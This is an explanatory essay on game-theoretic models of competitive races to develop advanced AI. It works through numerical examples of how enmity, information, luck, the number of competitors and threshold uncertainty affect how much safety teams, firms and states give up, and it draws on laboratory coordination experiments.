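The difference between strong and weak actors matters more when losing is itself a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first AI and assumes that this AI would be powerful enough to make finishing first very valuable.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A higher safety level means a lower loosening level x. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster, because the race ends before their systems are ready.

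When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any completely safe team, however skilled. If µ is 2, a sufficiently skilled team can take every precaution and still win.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between them. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that an enmity of 0.4 makes a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. When e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

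Enmity and Polborn's prize ratio measure the same thing on different scales. Winning instead of losing is worth e, and a disaster costs a loser 1 − e, so

π = e / (1 − e)

The prize ratio π is 0.1 when enmity e is 0.09, 1 when e is 0.5, and 9 when e is 0.9, and it grows without limit as e approaches 1. An actor that expects defeat to ruin it may therefore have a very high prize ratio even if victory would bring it only survival.

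### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level s and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team. But the cut also adds d to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and if µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

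In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability, and less capable teams take fewer precautions. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, for instance, a team's safety level is half its capability.

In the third case, all capabilities are public, and the result depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. Suppose Δ = 0.3 and the enmity e = 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. The rival would then expect almost 0.5 from winning, compared with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from letting the leader win. To remove the rival's incentive to overtake, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.6, where the rival expects 0.3 either way. In general, the leader's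 safety level is s = Δ/e, so it can be completely safe only if its margin is at least as large as the enmity.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

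In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to take fewer precautions. A team without this information has to choose one level of precaution for all these cases.

Making capabilities public raises the risk further in the first two rows. If teams know only their own capability, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. If capabilities are public, two strong teams can also push each other to low safety when they are closely matched. When µ is large, doubling it cuts the chance that two teams are both weak to a quarter, but only halves the chance that they are closely matched. In the third row, capability matters little and nearly every team is weak, so private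 knowledge is more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to the situation in which teams don't know their own capability. The researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard the task was or which approach would succeed. Such ignorance is unlikely to last as a technology matures, so this situation, the safest of the three, is also the hardest to preserve.

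### When the best performer can lose

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the danger of public knowledge to the assumptions that the team with the best score always wins, even if its lead is tiny, and that only the winner can cause harm. They consider both assumptions extreme, and Emery-Xu and colleagues relax them in their later paper.

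A generalisation of Armstrong's model keeps the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity for two states but adds luck. A state that leads by k wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the contest's decisiveness. Here m applies to the difference between the rivals, whereas α in Tullock's function applies to their ratio. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent. Armstrong's model is the case where m is infinite.

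In their illustration, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. Having no information is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

The result changes because the effect of luck depends on whether states know each other's capabilities. When a small lead no longer secures victory, closely matched states that know each other's capabilities quickly restore much of their safety. States that know they are far apart compete less in any case. But a weak state that cannot see its rival's capabilities never learns that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks, and it wins more often as luck plays a larger role in the contest.

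The second change makes the loser's precautions count too. Suppose neither state knows its capability and m is infinite, with µ and enmity as before. The formula gives a 20 per cent risk of disaster if only the winner's safety matters, and 56 per cent if the loser's matters equally. The risk is higher because each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but controls only half of the resulting safety. If each state privately knows its own capability and enmity is high, a further problem is that the loser is usually the weaker state, which takes fewer precautions.

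Higher enmity between competitors never makes their race safer. Enmity here depends on how much losing would hurt, so it can be high even between states that are not sworn enemies if the technology would greatly increase the winner's power. Conversely, bitter rivals developing a slightly better fighter jet may have little reason to cut corners, because losing would hardly hurt them. The prize ratio, which measures this enmity, is therefore specific to a contest, and a friendly history between two states does not guarantee that it is low.

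The missile race of the 1950s is their main historical example of a state that wrongly believed it was behind. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had forty missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four.

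South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it avoided a race because others did not realise how far it had got. By contrast, the United States learned from the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower began to treat an American satellite project as urgent after previously giving it low priority.

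These cases fit the model's account of how information affects urgency, but they are weaker evidence about safety. A country can build missiles quickly without being careless, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not measure the accident risk in any of these programmes. They also concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

### Leaders and laggards who can wait

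All the contests so far take place in a single round. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait for a technology to become safer. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of advancing one level in each period. At the top level, the technology is reliable and harmless. Below that, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues.

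Losing the race reduces a state's utility by e, and a disaster reduces it by 1, where e is less than 1. This makes e the same measure of enmity as in Armstrong's model. Each state can see how much the other knows.

As a simplified example, suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, and that deploying its best version now would give it a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Waiting yields −e. Deploying yields −0.1 − 0.6e, because the laggard still loses in the remaining 60 per cent of cases. It gains by deploying if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2 per cent, e would have to be above 0.83.

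Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model when they look at the least dangerous equilibrium in each case. The laggard gambles only if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success. A laggard that gambles becomes less dangerous as it catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. The researchers call the most worrying states "capable but frustrated laggards".

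The laggard waits when enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. If it then catches up, the danger increases, because two equally advanced states both deploy the weaker version before they have mastered the technology. If enmity is low enough, both wait until the technology is safe, and there is no risk.

A laggard can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects its rival to gamble, it may deploy a riskier version to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold then, because competition for the prize is enough to produce them.

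The laggard's choice also explains how a safety improvement can backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Just above 17 per cent, the laggard can hold back, and above about 20 per cent the leader can wait too. Cutting the chance of disaster per attempt from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore brings the laggard back into the race and raises the overall risk. Once both states are deploying their most powerful version, further improvements reduce the risk.

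### Are close races more dangerous?

In Armstrong's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, an exact tie is the worst position because both teams abandon their precautions entirely. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap. In both models, the weaker side is willing to take larger risks, but the models differ on whether those risks matter.

When all capabilities are public in Armstrong's model, the laggard has a lower safety level than the leader (0.3 against 0.6 in the earlier example) but does no harm, because the leader is certain to win and only the winner can cause a disaster. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind can still win, and its attempt can end in disaster whether or not it was likely to win. Tied states also have less reason to hurry, because each may still be the first to master a safe version, an option Armstrong's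 teams don't have.

Enmity can reverse the comparison even without waiting or luck in research. Adding different levels of enmity to Polborn's model, with α = 3 and risk proportional to x, gives the following lowest equilibrium risks. The figures apply if full loosening would be even more dangerous.

| Enmity (e) | Prize ratio (π) | Evenly matched rivals | One rival wins 80% under equal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
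| 0.09 | 0.1 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 55% | 61% |

At low enmity, both sides have almost the same amount to lose, and an unequal contest is safer than an equal one because a small lead is less useful. At an enmity of 0.9, on a scale where victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the stronger rival can expect 0.82 if there is no catastrophe, and the weaker only 0.28. A given improvement in its odds therefore justifies almost three times as much added danger for the weaker rival as for the stronger. This outweighs the smaller benefit of a lead, so the weaker rival pulls both sides to looser rules than those at which two equals could have stopped.

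## How the number of competitors changes the risk

Most of the examples so far have had two rivals. Polborn argues that two competitors are the worst case for a shared catastrophe as long as no actor's prize ratio π is above 1, and that adding more never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium. By contrast, more rivals usually make things worse when people share a resource. If ten factories share a lake, each suffers only a tenth of the damage from its own waste, so it has less reason to hold back than if there were two.

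Adding competitors weakens an actor's reason to loosen its safety rules but not its reason for caution, because an actor that dies in a catastrophe loses just as much however many others die with it. With α = 3, an actor that loosens its rules 10 per cent further than a single rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 57 per cent. Against nine rivals, the same step raises it only from 10 to 13 per cent.

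A larger group also has an effect in the other direction, because each actor expects a smaller share of the prize and so has slightly less to lose. With π = 0.1, each actor's stake in surviving falls from 1.05 with two actors to 1.01 with ten, a minor change compared with the drop in what a lead can achieve.

### Why larger steps weaken the effect

Polborn's comparison relies on the local test for very small steps, which is not enough when there are three or more actors.

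With ten actors, π = 0.1, α = 30 and a risk that rises in proportion to x, the lowest equilibrium risk under the local test is 21 per cent, where each actor's expected payoff is −0.203. But if one actor loosens its safety rules 10 per cent further, its chance of winning rises from 10 to 66 per cent. The risk of catastrophe rises to 23 per cent, but the actor's payoff still improves to −0.181. The actor will therefore loosen further, so the common level is not an equilibrium.

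The lowest risk at which no actor gains from a step of any size is about 34 per cent. This is below the 41.7 per cent for two actors, but the improvement is much smaller than the local test implies. The table gives both figures for different numbers of actors, all with π = 0.1.

| Number of actors | α = 3, small steps only | α = 3, steps of any size | α = 30, small steps only | α = 30, steps of any size |
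|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 12.4% | 31.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 24.9% |

Polborn's charts of risk against the number of actors follow the small-step figures, so they overstate the benefit of extra competitors, especially in a decisive contest.

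The figures for ten actors at α = 3 match those for a weak actor facing one rival that wins 90 per cent of the time under equal rules, because nine equal rivals are as hard to beat as one rival whose strength term is nine times as large. In both cases, the actor needs a large step to get close to an even chance.

Each of two equal rivals starts with an even chance of winning. The first small step by either one adds at least as much to its chance of winning, per unit of proportional loosening, as a step of any size does for a member of a larger group. When the risk is proportional to x and π is at most 1, this is enough for Polborn's conclusion to hold, and no larger group has to accept a higher risk than two actors do, whatever the value of α.

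The conclusion can fail for other patterns of risk. Suppose the risk climbs to 6 per cent just beyond the safe level, then hardly rises up to full loosening, which is ten times the safe level. Let π be 0.1 and α be 3. Two actors can keep rules that leave almost no risk, because an actor that dropped all its rules would cut its payoff from 0.05 to 0.034. Among ten actors, the same move would raise the actor's payoff from 0.01 to 0.033, so all ten end up at full loosening, with a risk of 6 per cent.

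This example satisfies all of Polborn's assumptions, so his claim is not true in general. His proof assumes that the local test identifies the safest equilibrium, but in this example the test does not. When a large relaxation is hardly more dangerous than a small one, actors in a larger group are more tempted by the large one because each starts with less of the prize. The same was true in the earlier game with only strict and loose rules, where deterring ten actors took a higher risk than deterring two.

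Even where Polborn's conclusion holds, competitors may not benefit from there being more of them. The added safety mainly benefits people outside the contest. At α = 3, ten actors face about half the risk that two do, but each expects a payoff of −0.025 instead of −0.02 because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize.

### Eager newcomers and firms with little to lose

A new competitor may also be more eager than the existing ones, and the most eager actor determines which common levels can hold. Suppose two actors with π = 0.1 become ten. At α = 3, one newcomer with a π of about 0.21 is enough to push the lowest equilibrium risk back up to its two-actor level of 6.7 per cent. At α = 30, a π of only 0.14 is enough to restore the two-actor risk. If newcomers vary much in how eager they are, a larger group could easily be more dangerous.

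Polborn considers it a mild assumption that π is at most 1. An actor with a π of 1 would accept an even chance of winning the prize or causing the catastrophe rather than survive without the prize, and he thinks almost everyone would refuse that gamble. This is plausible for a person facing death, but less plausible for a firm that is not liable for harm to others or a state that expects defeat to ruin it.

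When π is above 1, the number of actors that produces the highest risk is greater than two. With proportional risk, it is close to 1 + √(1 + π). If π is 9, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.9, and α is 3, the lowest equilibrium risk is 55 per cent for two actors, 61 per cent for four and 56 per cent for ten. With these values, a larger group is safer than a pair only if it has more than eleven actors.

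The effect is stronger still in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms but note that their argument for an upper limit on the technology also works for more. In their leading example, a contest function divides a prize between the firms as profit. A firm with half the market can at most double its share, while a firm with a tenth can increase its share up to tenfold. A further advance that would raise profits by 5 per cent for one of two equal firms would raise them by 9 per cent for one of ten. The ten firms would therefore tolerate a disaster rate 1.8 times as high before they were all willing to stop.

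### Who can cause the catastrophe

Polborn's result also depends on the loosest-actor rule, under which ten actors at the same safety level create no more danger than one would alone. Under other rules, each extra actor can add to the danger or make a careful actor's precautions less likely to matter.

The next table uses π = 0.1 and α = 1, and assumes that the risk each actor creates rises in proportion to its own loosening. Each figure is the total risk at the safest equilibrium in which all actors loosen equally.

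| What determines the risk | 2 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loosest actor | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Each actor independently | 4.6% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| The winner only | 4.3% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

When the risks are independent, each actor is more careful if there are ten actors than if there are two. Its own chance of causing a disaster is 0.9 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent. But the overall risk is still higher with ten, because five times as many actors could cause a disaster.

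If only the winner can cause a disaster, an actor's precautions matter only when it wins. Each of ten equal actors wins a tenth of the time, so its own caution does little to protect it from disaster. Armstrong and colleagues make the same assumption, and their formula also gives a higher risk with more teams. With µ = 2 and e = 1, and when nobody knows any team's capability, two teams take every precaution, whereas five run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

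Polborn's rule suits a danger like igniting the atmosphere, while the assumption of independent risks suits laboratory accidents. AI could involve both, because all developers may be approaching the same unknown level of capability at which control fails, and each can also make its own mistakes.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In a later paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that a more fragmented industry is both faster and more dangerous, the opposite of Polborn's earlier conclusion. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to AGI, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. The industry's total resources are fixed, and when more firms share them, more goes to speed and less to safety.

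A simpler race with assumed numbers illustrates the mechanism. Equal firms share the pool, and each decides what fraction of its budget to spend on speed, which replaces x. Only the winner can cause doom, with a probability proportional to the fraction it spends on speed. The table uses π = 0.1 and α = 1.5. Its last column gives a firm's expected payoff if it achieves AGI itself, on a scale where doom is −1 and losing the race without doom is 0.

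| Number of firms | Chance of doom when AGI arrives | Expected payoff from achieving AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.030 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 9.3% | −0.002 |
| 10 | 10.9% | −0.020 |

Ten firms together spend 1.7 times as much on speed as two firms do, out of the same pool. The sign in the last column changes between three firms and four, which corresponds to what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. A firm gains on average from achieving AGI when the market is below this size and loses on average when it is above, but it still races.

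With four firms in the example, each expects −0.070 from the race as a whole. If one withdrew and the others changed nothing, it would still face the danger and expect −0.093. According to UChicago Harris (2026), this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

In this example, the rule about which firm can cause the catastrophe determines whether more firms raise or lower the risk. The fixed pool alone does not reverse Polborn's result. If the risk depended on the loosest firm instead of the winner, dividing the same pool among ten firms instead of two would lower the smallest sustainable risk from 3.4 to 1.3 per cent.

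Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms can add another danger if safety work costs large and small firms the same amount. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources and every firm spends 40 per cent of its budget on safety. Each firm then has 20 units for safety if there are two equal firms, but only 4 if there are ten. If a thorough test programme costs 15, none of the ten can afford one, even though the industry's total safety spending is unchanged. The firms could avoid this problem by sharing their safety work. Such sharing is unnecessary in Polborn's model, where keeping a restriction costs nothing.

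The risk also depends on whether a newcomer adds resources to the industry. The supply of computer chips and skilled researchers may be nearly fixed in the short run, so a new laboratory has to take them from others. Over a longer period, a promising industry attracts more of both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom changes sign at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer firms.

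One possible reason is that more resources end the race sooner. If firms expect to gain from the race, an earlier finish makes that gain more valuable, so they have more to lose by finishing carelessly. In a crowded market, where firms expect to lose from the race, an earlier finish brings that loss closer and leaves them with less to protect.

### When competing costs money

So far, the number of competitors has been fixed. When competing is expensive, that number depends partly on who thinks the contest is worth entering. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research, win or lose. A team's chance of success rises with its own investment and falls with its rivals', and even a team without rivals may fail because the problem is too hard.

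The teams in their main model try to maximise their chance of winning, subject to not making an expected loss. Each team has a competition coefficient,

ρ = a/c − b

where a is the highest chance of success its technology allows, c is the cost of a unit of investment and b measures the difficulty of the problem. The prize is worth 1. The coefficient is the total investment, from all teams together, at which the team just breaks even.

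Suppose two teams both have c = 0.1 and b = 2, but one has a = 0.8 and the other a = 0.7. Their coefficients are 6 and 5. The stronger team invests 6, which costs 0.6 and gives it a 60 per cent chance of success, so it breaks even. The weaker team would make a loss on any investment, so it stays out.

If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, they can all compete, but their investments still add up to 6. Ten such teams together do as much research as one would alone, with the same 60 per cent chance of success. This follows from the assumption that even a single team spends until it has nothing left to gain. In an ordinary Tullock contest with α = 1, however, each contestant maximises its profit, and total spending rises with the number of contestants. Two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half in total, while ten each spend 9 per cent, or 90 per cent in total.

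These Tullock figures also help explain why the rule about who can cause a catastrophe matters so much. As the number of rivals grows, each loosens less but the group loosens more in total. The danger therefore falls if it depends only on the actor that loosens most, and rises if it builds up with the whole group's loosening. Charging for each step of loosening reduces the amount of loosening and may drive some actors out, but it does not by itself change this pattern.

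Naudé and Dimitri also consider the case where the stronger team maximises profit while the weaker one still maximises its chance of winning. In the example, the stronger team would then invest only 2 if it had no rival. That leaves room for the weaker team to enter, and in equilibrium the stronger team invests 0.875 and the weaker one 4.125. The number of competitors rises from one to two, yet total investment falls from 6 to 5, so the number of teams is a poor measure of how intense the competition is.

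They conclude that the field is unlikely ever to be large, with about half a dozen serious contenders, and regard this as good for safety. But the teams in their model choose only how much to invest, so the model cannot show whether six contenders are safer than two or twenty. They rely on the model of Armstrong and colleagues to link the number of contenders to safety. Under Polborn's rule, a small field would be bad for safety if the actors were equally eager and risk were proportional.

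Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. A first-mover advantage can lead competitors to deploy AI too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But costly mistakes can also lead a firm to delay entry to learn from a rival's experience at no cost, and then too few firms enter.

Polborn's conclusion that a third competitor reduces the danger therefore holds only if the catastrophe depends on the loosest actor and harms each actor at least as much as the prize would benefit it, and if the newcomer is no more eager than the others. The risk must also keep rising as rules loosen, so that a large step is substantially more dangerous than a small one. AI laboratories probably do not meet all of these conditions, because they can have separate accidents and their owners can lose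 only what they have invested. For them, the models give more reason to expect that an additional competitor would raise the risk.

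## More than one equilibrium: which level of loosening is reached

Most of the risks calculated so far are the lowest possible in equilibrium. With two actors, π = 0.1, α = 3 and a risk proportional to x, every common level of loosening is an equilibrium, from the level that gives a 6.7 per cent risk up to full loosening.

If full loosening carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, an actor's expected payoff ranges from −0.02 in the strictest equilibrium to −0.475 in the loosest. Even the most eager actor prefers the strictest, because when all actors loosen equally, the amount of loosening changes the danger but not anyone's odds of winning. Yet each actor has to choose without knowing whether the others will aim for that equilibrium.

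The range has no gaps in this example because each further one per cent of loosening adds more risk than the one before. With other patterns of risk it can have gaps, because no actor has a reason to stop within a stretch of loosening where the risk hardly rises.

### Two senses of stability

The equilibria in this range are stable in the sense that no single actor gains by moving, but not in the stronger sense that play returns to them after a disturbance. Play instead stays where the disturbance leaves it, like a marble pushed across a flat table.

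Suppose both actors are at the 6.7 per cent risk level and one mistakenly loosens to the 10 per cent level. Its rival's payoff falls from −0.02 to −0.079, and the rival can raise it to −0.055 by loosening to the same level. The actor that made the mistake is also worse off, so it would reverse if it noticed before its rival matched it. Once both have loosened, neither has any reason to go back, because reversing alone no longer reduces the danger.

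In this example, the best reply to a rival at any level with a risk of 6.7 per cent or more is to match that level. Below 6.7 per cent, the best reply is to loosen further than the rival. If one actor is at 3 per cent, the other does best at 4.6, and if they keep taking turns they move to 5.8, then 6.5, and so on towards 6.7. If both are at the same level above 6.7 per cent, neither gains by tightening, so the excessive looseness persists.

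Rivals can also match each other's tightening, so two of them can move to a stricter level. Suppose both are at 20 per cent and one tightens to 10. It now wins only one time in nine, and its payoff falls from −0.16 to −0.191. But its rival is now the only source of the extra danger and does best to tighten to 10 per cent too, which raises both payoffs to −0.055. The first actor has to bear the disadvantage only until its rival responds.

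This route does not work with three or more actors. If one tightens its rules, at least two others remain at the old level, and none of them can lower the risk alone. But if one actor loosens its rules by mistake, all the others still have a reason to loosen theirs to match. Larger groups therefore tend to move towards looser rules after a mistake, and they need a joint decision to move back.

### The case for the safest equilibrium

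There is a reasonable argument that none of this matters much, because sensible actors would pick the best equilibrium from the start. Polborn takes it from Jack Hirshleifer's work on public goods whose supply depends on the smallest contribution, as a chain's strength depends on its weakest link. Here the public good is safety, and the actor with the loosest rules makes the smallest contribution.

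People contribute more than usual under this rule because nobody can rely on others to make up for their shortfall. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used this to explain why people are unusually unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

The clearest version of the selection argument is the two-person diagram redrawn in Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Each person matches the other's contribution up to a personal maximum, so any equal contributions up to the lower maximum form an equilibrium. Hirshleifer expected the two people to end at the top of that range. The less willing contributor therefore sets the limit, much as the most eager actor does in Polborn's model.

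Hirshleifer's contributors pay for what they give, so beyond that limit one of them would lose by giving more even if the other did the same. Polborn's actors would all prefer everyone to be stricter than in their strictest equilibrium, all the way to the safe level. So even if they coordinate perfectly on that equilibrium, they still face a danger that none of them wants.

Polborn adds that the coordination problem disappears if the actors move one after another. Suppose one of two actors publicly fixes its level and the other then responds. At α = 1, the lowest equilibrium risk is 2.3 per cent. The first actor knows its rival will match any looser level and overtake any stricter one, so it does best to choose 2.3 per cent.

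At α = 3 the first actor has an even better option, which Polborn overlooks. If it withdraws completely, its rival is sure to win and has no reason to accept any risk, just like a sole developer. The first actor then gets 0 instead of −0.02. The more dangerous equilibria disappear in both cases, but only if the first actor cannot change its mind. After withdrawing, it would soon be tempted to loosen its rules again, and a rival that expected this would not stay at the safe level.

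Laboratory evidence supports the idea that moving in sequence helps. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), subjects who moved in sequence behaved very much as the theory predicts, while those who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards the ideal outcome.

### What people do in minimum-effort games

The best-known evidence against automatic coordination comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, in which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had students play a weakest-link game for money. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. A student's payment in each round was

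$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and everyone could see that 7 was the best.

The groups still did badly. The students' first choices varied widely. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest choice, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had dropped to an effort of 1, which was the most common choice in every group by the end.

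The experimenters then made effort free, so choosing 7 could never cost a student anything. In the first round 84 per cent chose it, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The members of a group that cooperates for free may therefore learn nothing about whether they will cooperate at a cost.

The same students also played in pairs. Crawford concludes that most people consider the highest effort a good bet in a small group but not in a large one. Students seemed to try to influence their partner's later choices only in the pairs that stayed together for several rounds. In a pair, one player can raise the minimum by raising their effort first and waiting for the other to follow, just as one of two rivals can lead the other to stricter rules.

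The difference between small and large groups also follows from the payments. If the others choose either 1 or 7, a student should choose 7 only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is at least a half. A single partner therefore has to be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others choosing independently has to be about 95 per cent likely to do so.

This complicates the earlier finding that adding actors reduces the danger when the prize ratio is equal and the risk is proportional to x. That finding compares the safest equilibria of small and large groups. If a large group is much less likely to reach its safest equilibrium, a pair may be safer in practice.

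### Why a race may be harder than the laboratory game

Van Huyck's students were not competing for a prize. A student who chose an effort of 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others did, so gained nothing from their extra effort. In a race, an actor with looser safety rules than its rivals does gain from their restraint. The best outcome in the laboratory was also an equilibrium, but complete restraint in the race may not be one.

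The loss from a wrong guess also differs. Suppose an actor is unsure whether its rival will stay at the common level or loosen by 10 per cent. The actor takes an unnecessary risk if it loosens and the rival stays, and falls behind if it stays and the rival loosens. The table gives both losses for two actors with π = 0.1 and α = 3. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to loosen before loosening becomes the actor's better choice.

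| Risk at the common level | Loss from loosening if the rival stays | Loss from staying if the rival loosens | Chance of the rival loosening that justifies doing so too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.0004 | 0.0066 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 40% |
| 12% | 0.0064 | 0.0062 | 51% |
| 20% | 0.0155 | 0.0055 | 74% |

At the strictest equilibrium, an actor should loosen if it thinks there is even a 7 per cent chance that its rival will. The two would probably not stay at that equilibrium's 6.7 per cent danger for long, since neither can be that sure of the other. As the danger grows, loosening needlessly does an actor more harm, and by about 12 per cent it should loosen only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. In the laboratory, a pair faced even odds at every step.

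By the same calculation, a sudden collapse is unlikely. An actor at the strictest equilibrium would have to be about 95 per cent sure that its rival was dropping all its rules before dropping all of its own became its best choice. If the risk is proportional to x, mild mistrust between two rivals therefore leads to gradual loosening that stops well short of the maximum.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

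Part of this difficulty comes from uncertainty about the danger threshold. If both actors knew exactly where it was, they could loosen their rules to just short of it and stop. They would share the prize at no risk, and neither would loosen further, however decisive the contest, because doing so would be certain to destroy both.

Exact knowledge isn't necessary. Suppose the actors know that the threshold lies between a level L, which is safe, and a higher level H, and that every point in between is equally likely. Two actors with π = 0.1 can both stop at L, with no risk, provided that

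(H − L) / L ≤ 42/α

Restraint weakens gradually once the uncertain range is more than 14 times as wide as the safe level at α = 3, or more than 1.4 times as wide at α = 30. At α = 30, the lowest equilibrium risk is 12.5 per cent when the range is twice as wide as the safe level and 36 per cent when it is ten times as wide.

The condition again comes from the survival elasticity. When the range is narrow, each step past L uses up much of the remaining safety, so even a much better chance of winning doesn't justify the step.

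### Threshold experiments

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of threshold uncertainty directly, although without a contest, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15.

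The students first proposed a non-binding target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of a personal contribution. Each student went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €16 if nobody bought any.

In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In others the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the value after the students had chosen.

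| What the students did not know | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was uncertain | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference, but when the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. In 16 of them, the students bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four reduced the chance of the loss to between 80 and 93 per cent, but still suffered it when the wheel was spun.

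Students facing an uncertain threshold still proposed higher targets than the other groups and pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each, but they then bought only about eight. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. The two failures there each happened because one person broke a pledge.

The payments explain the difference. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, buying the missing chip saves the buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Every chip also pays €0.05, so an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20.

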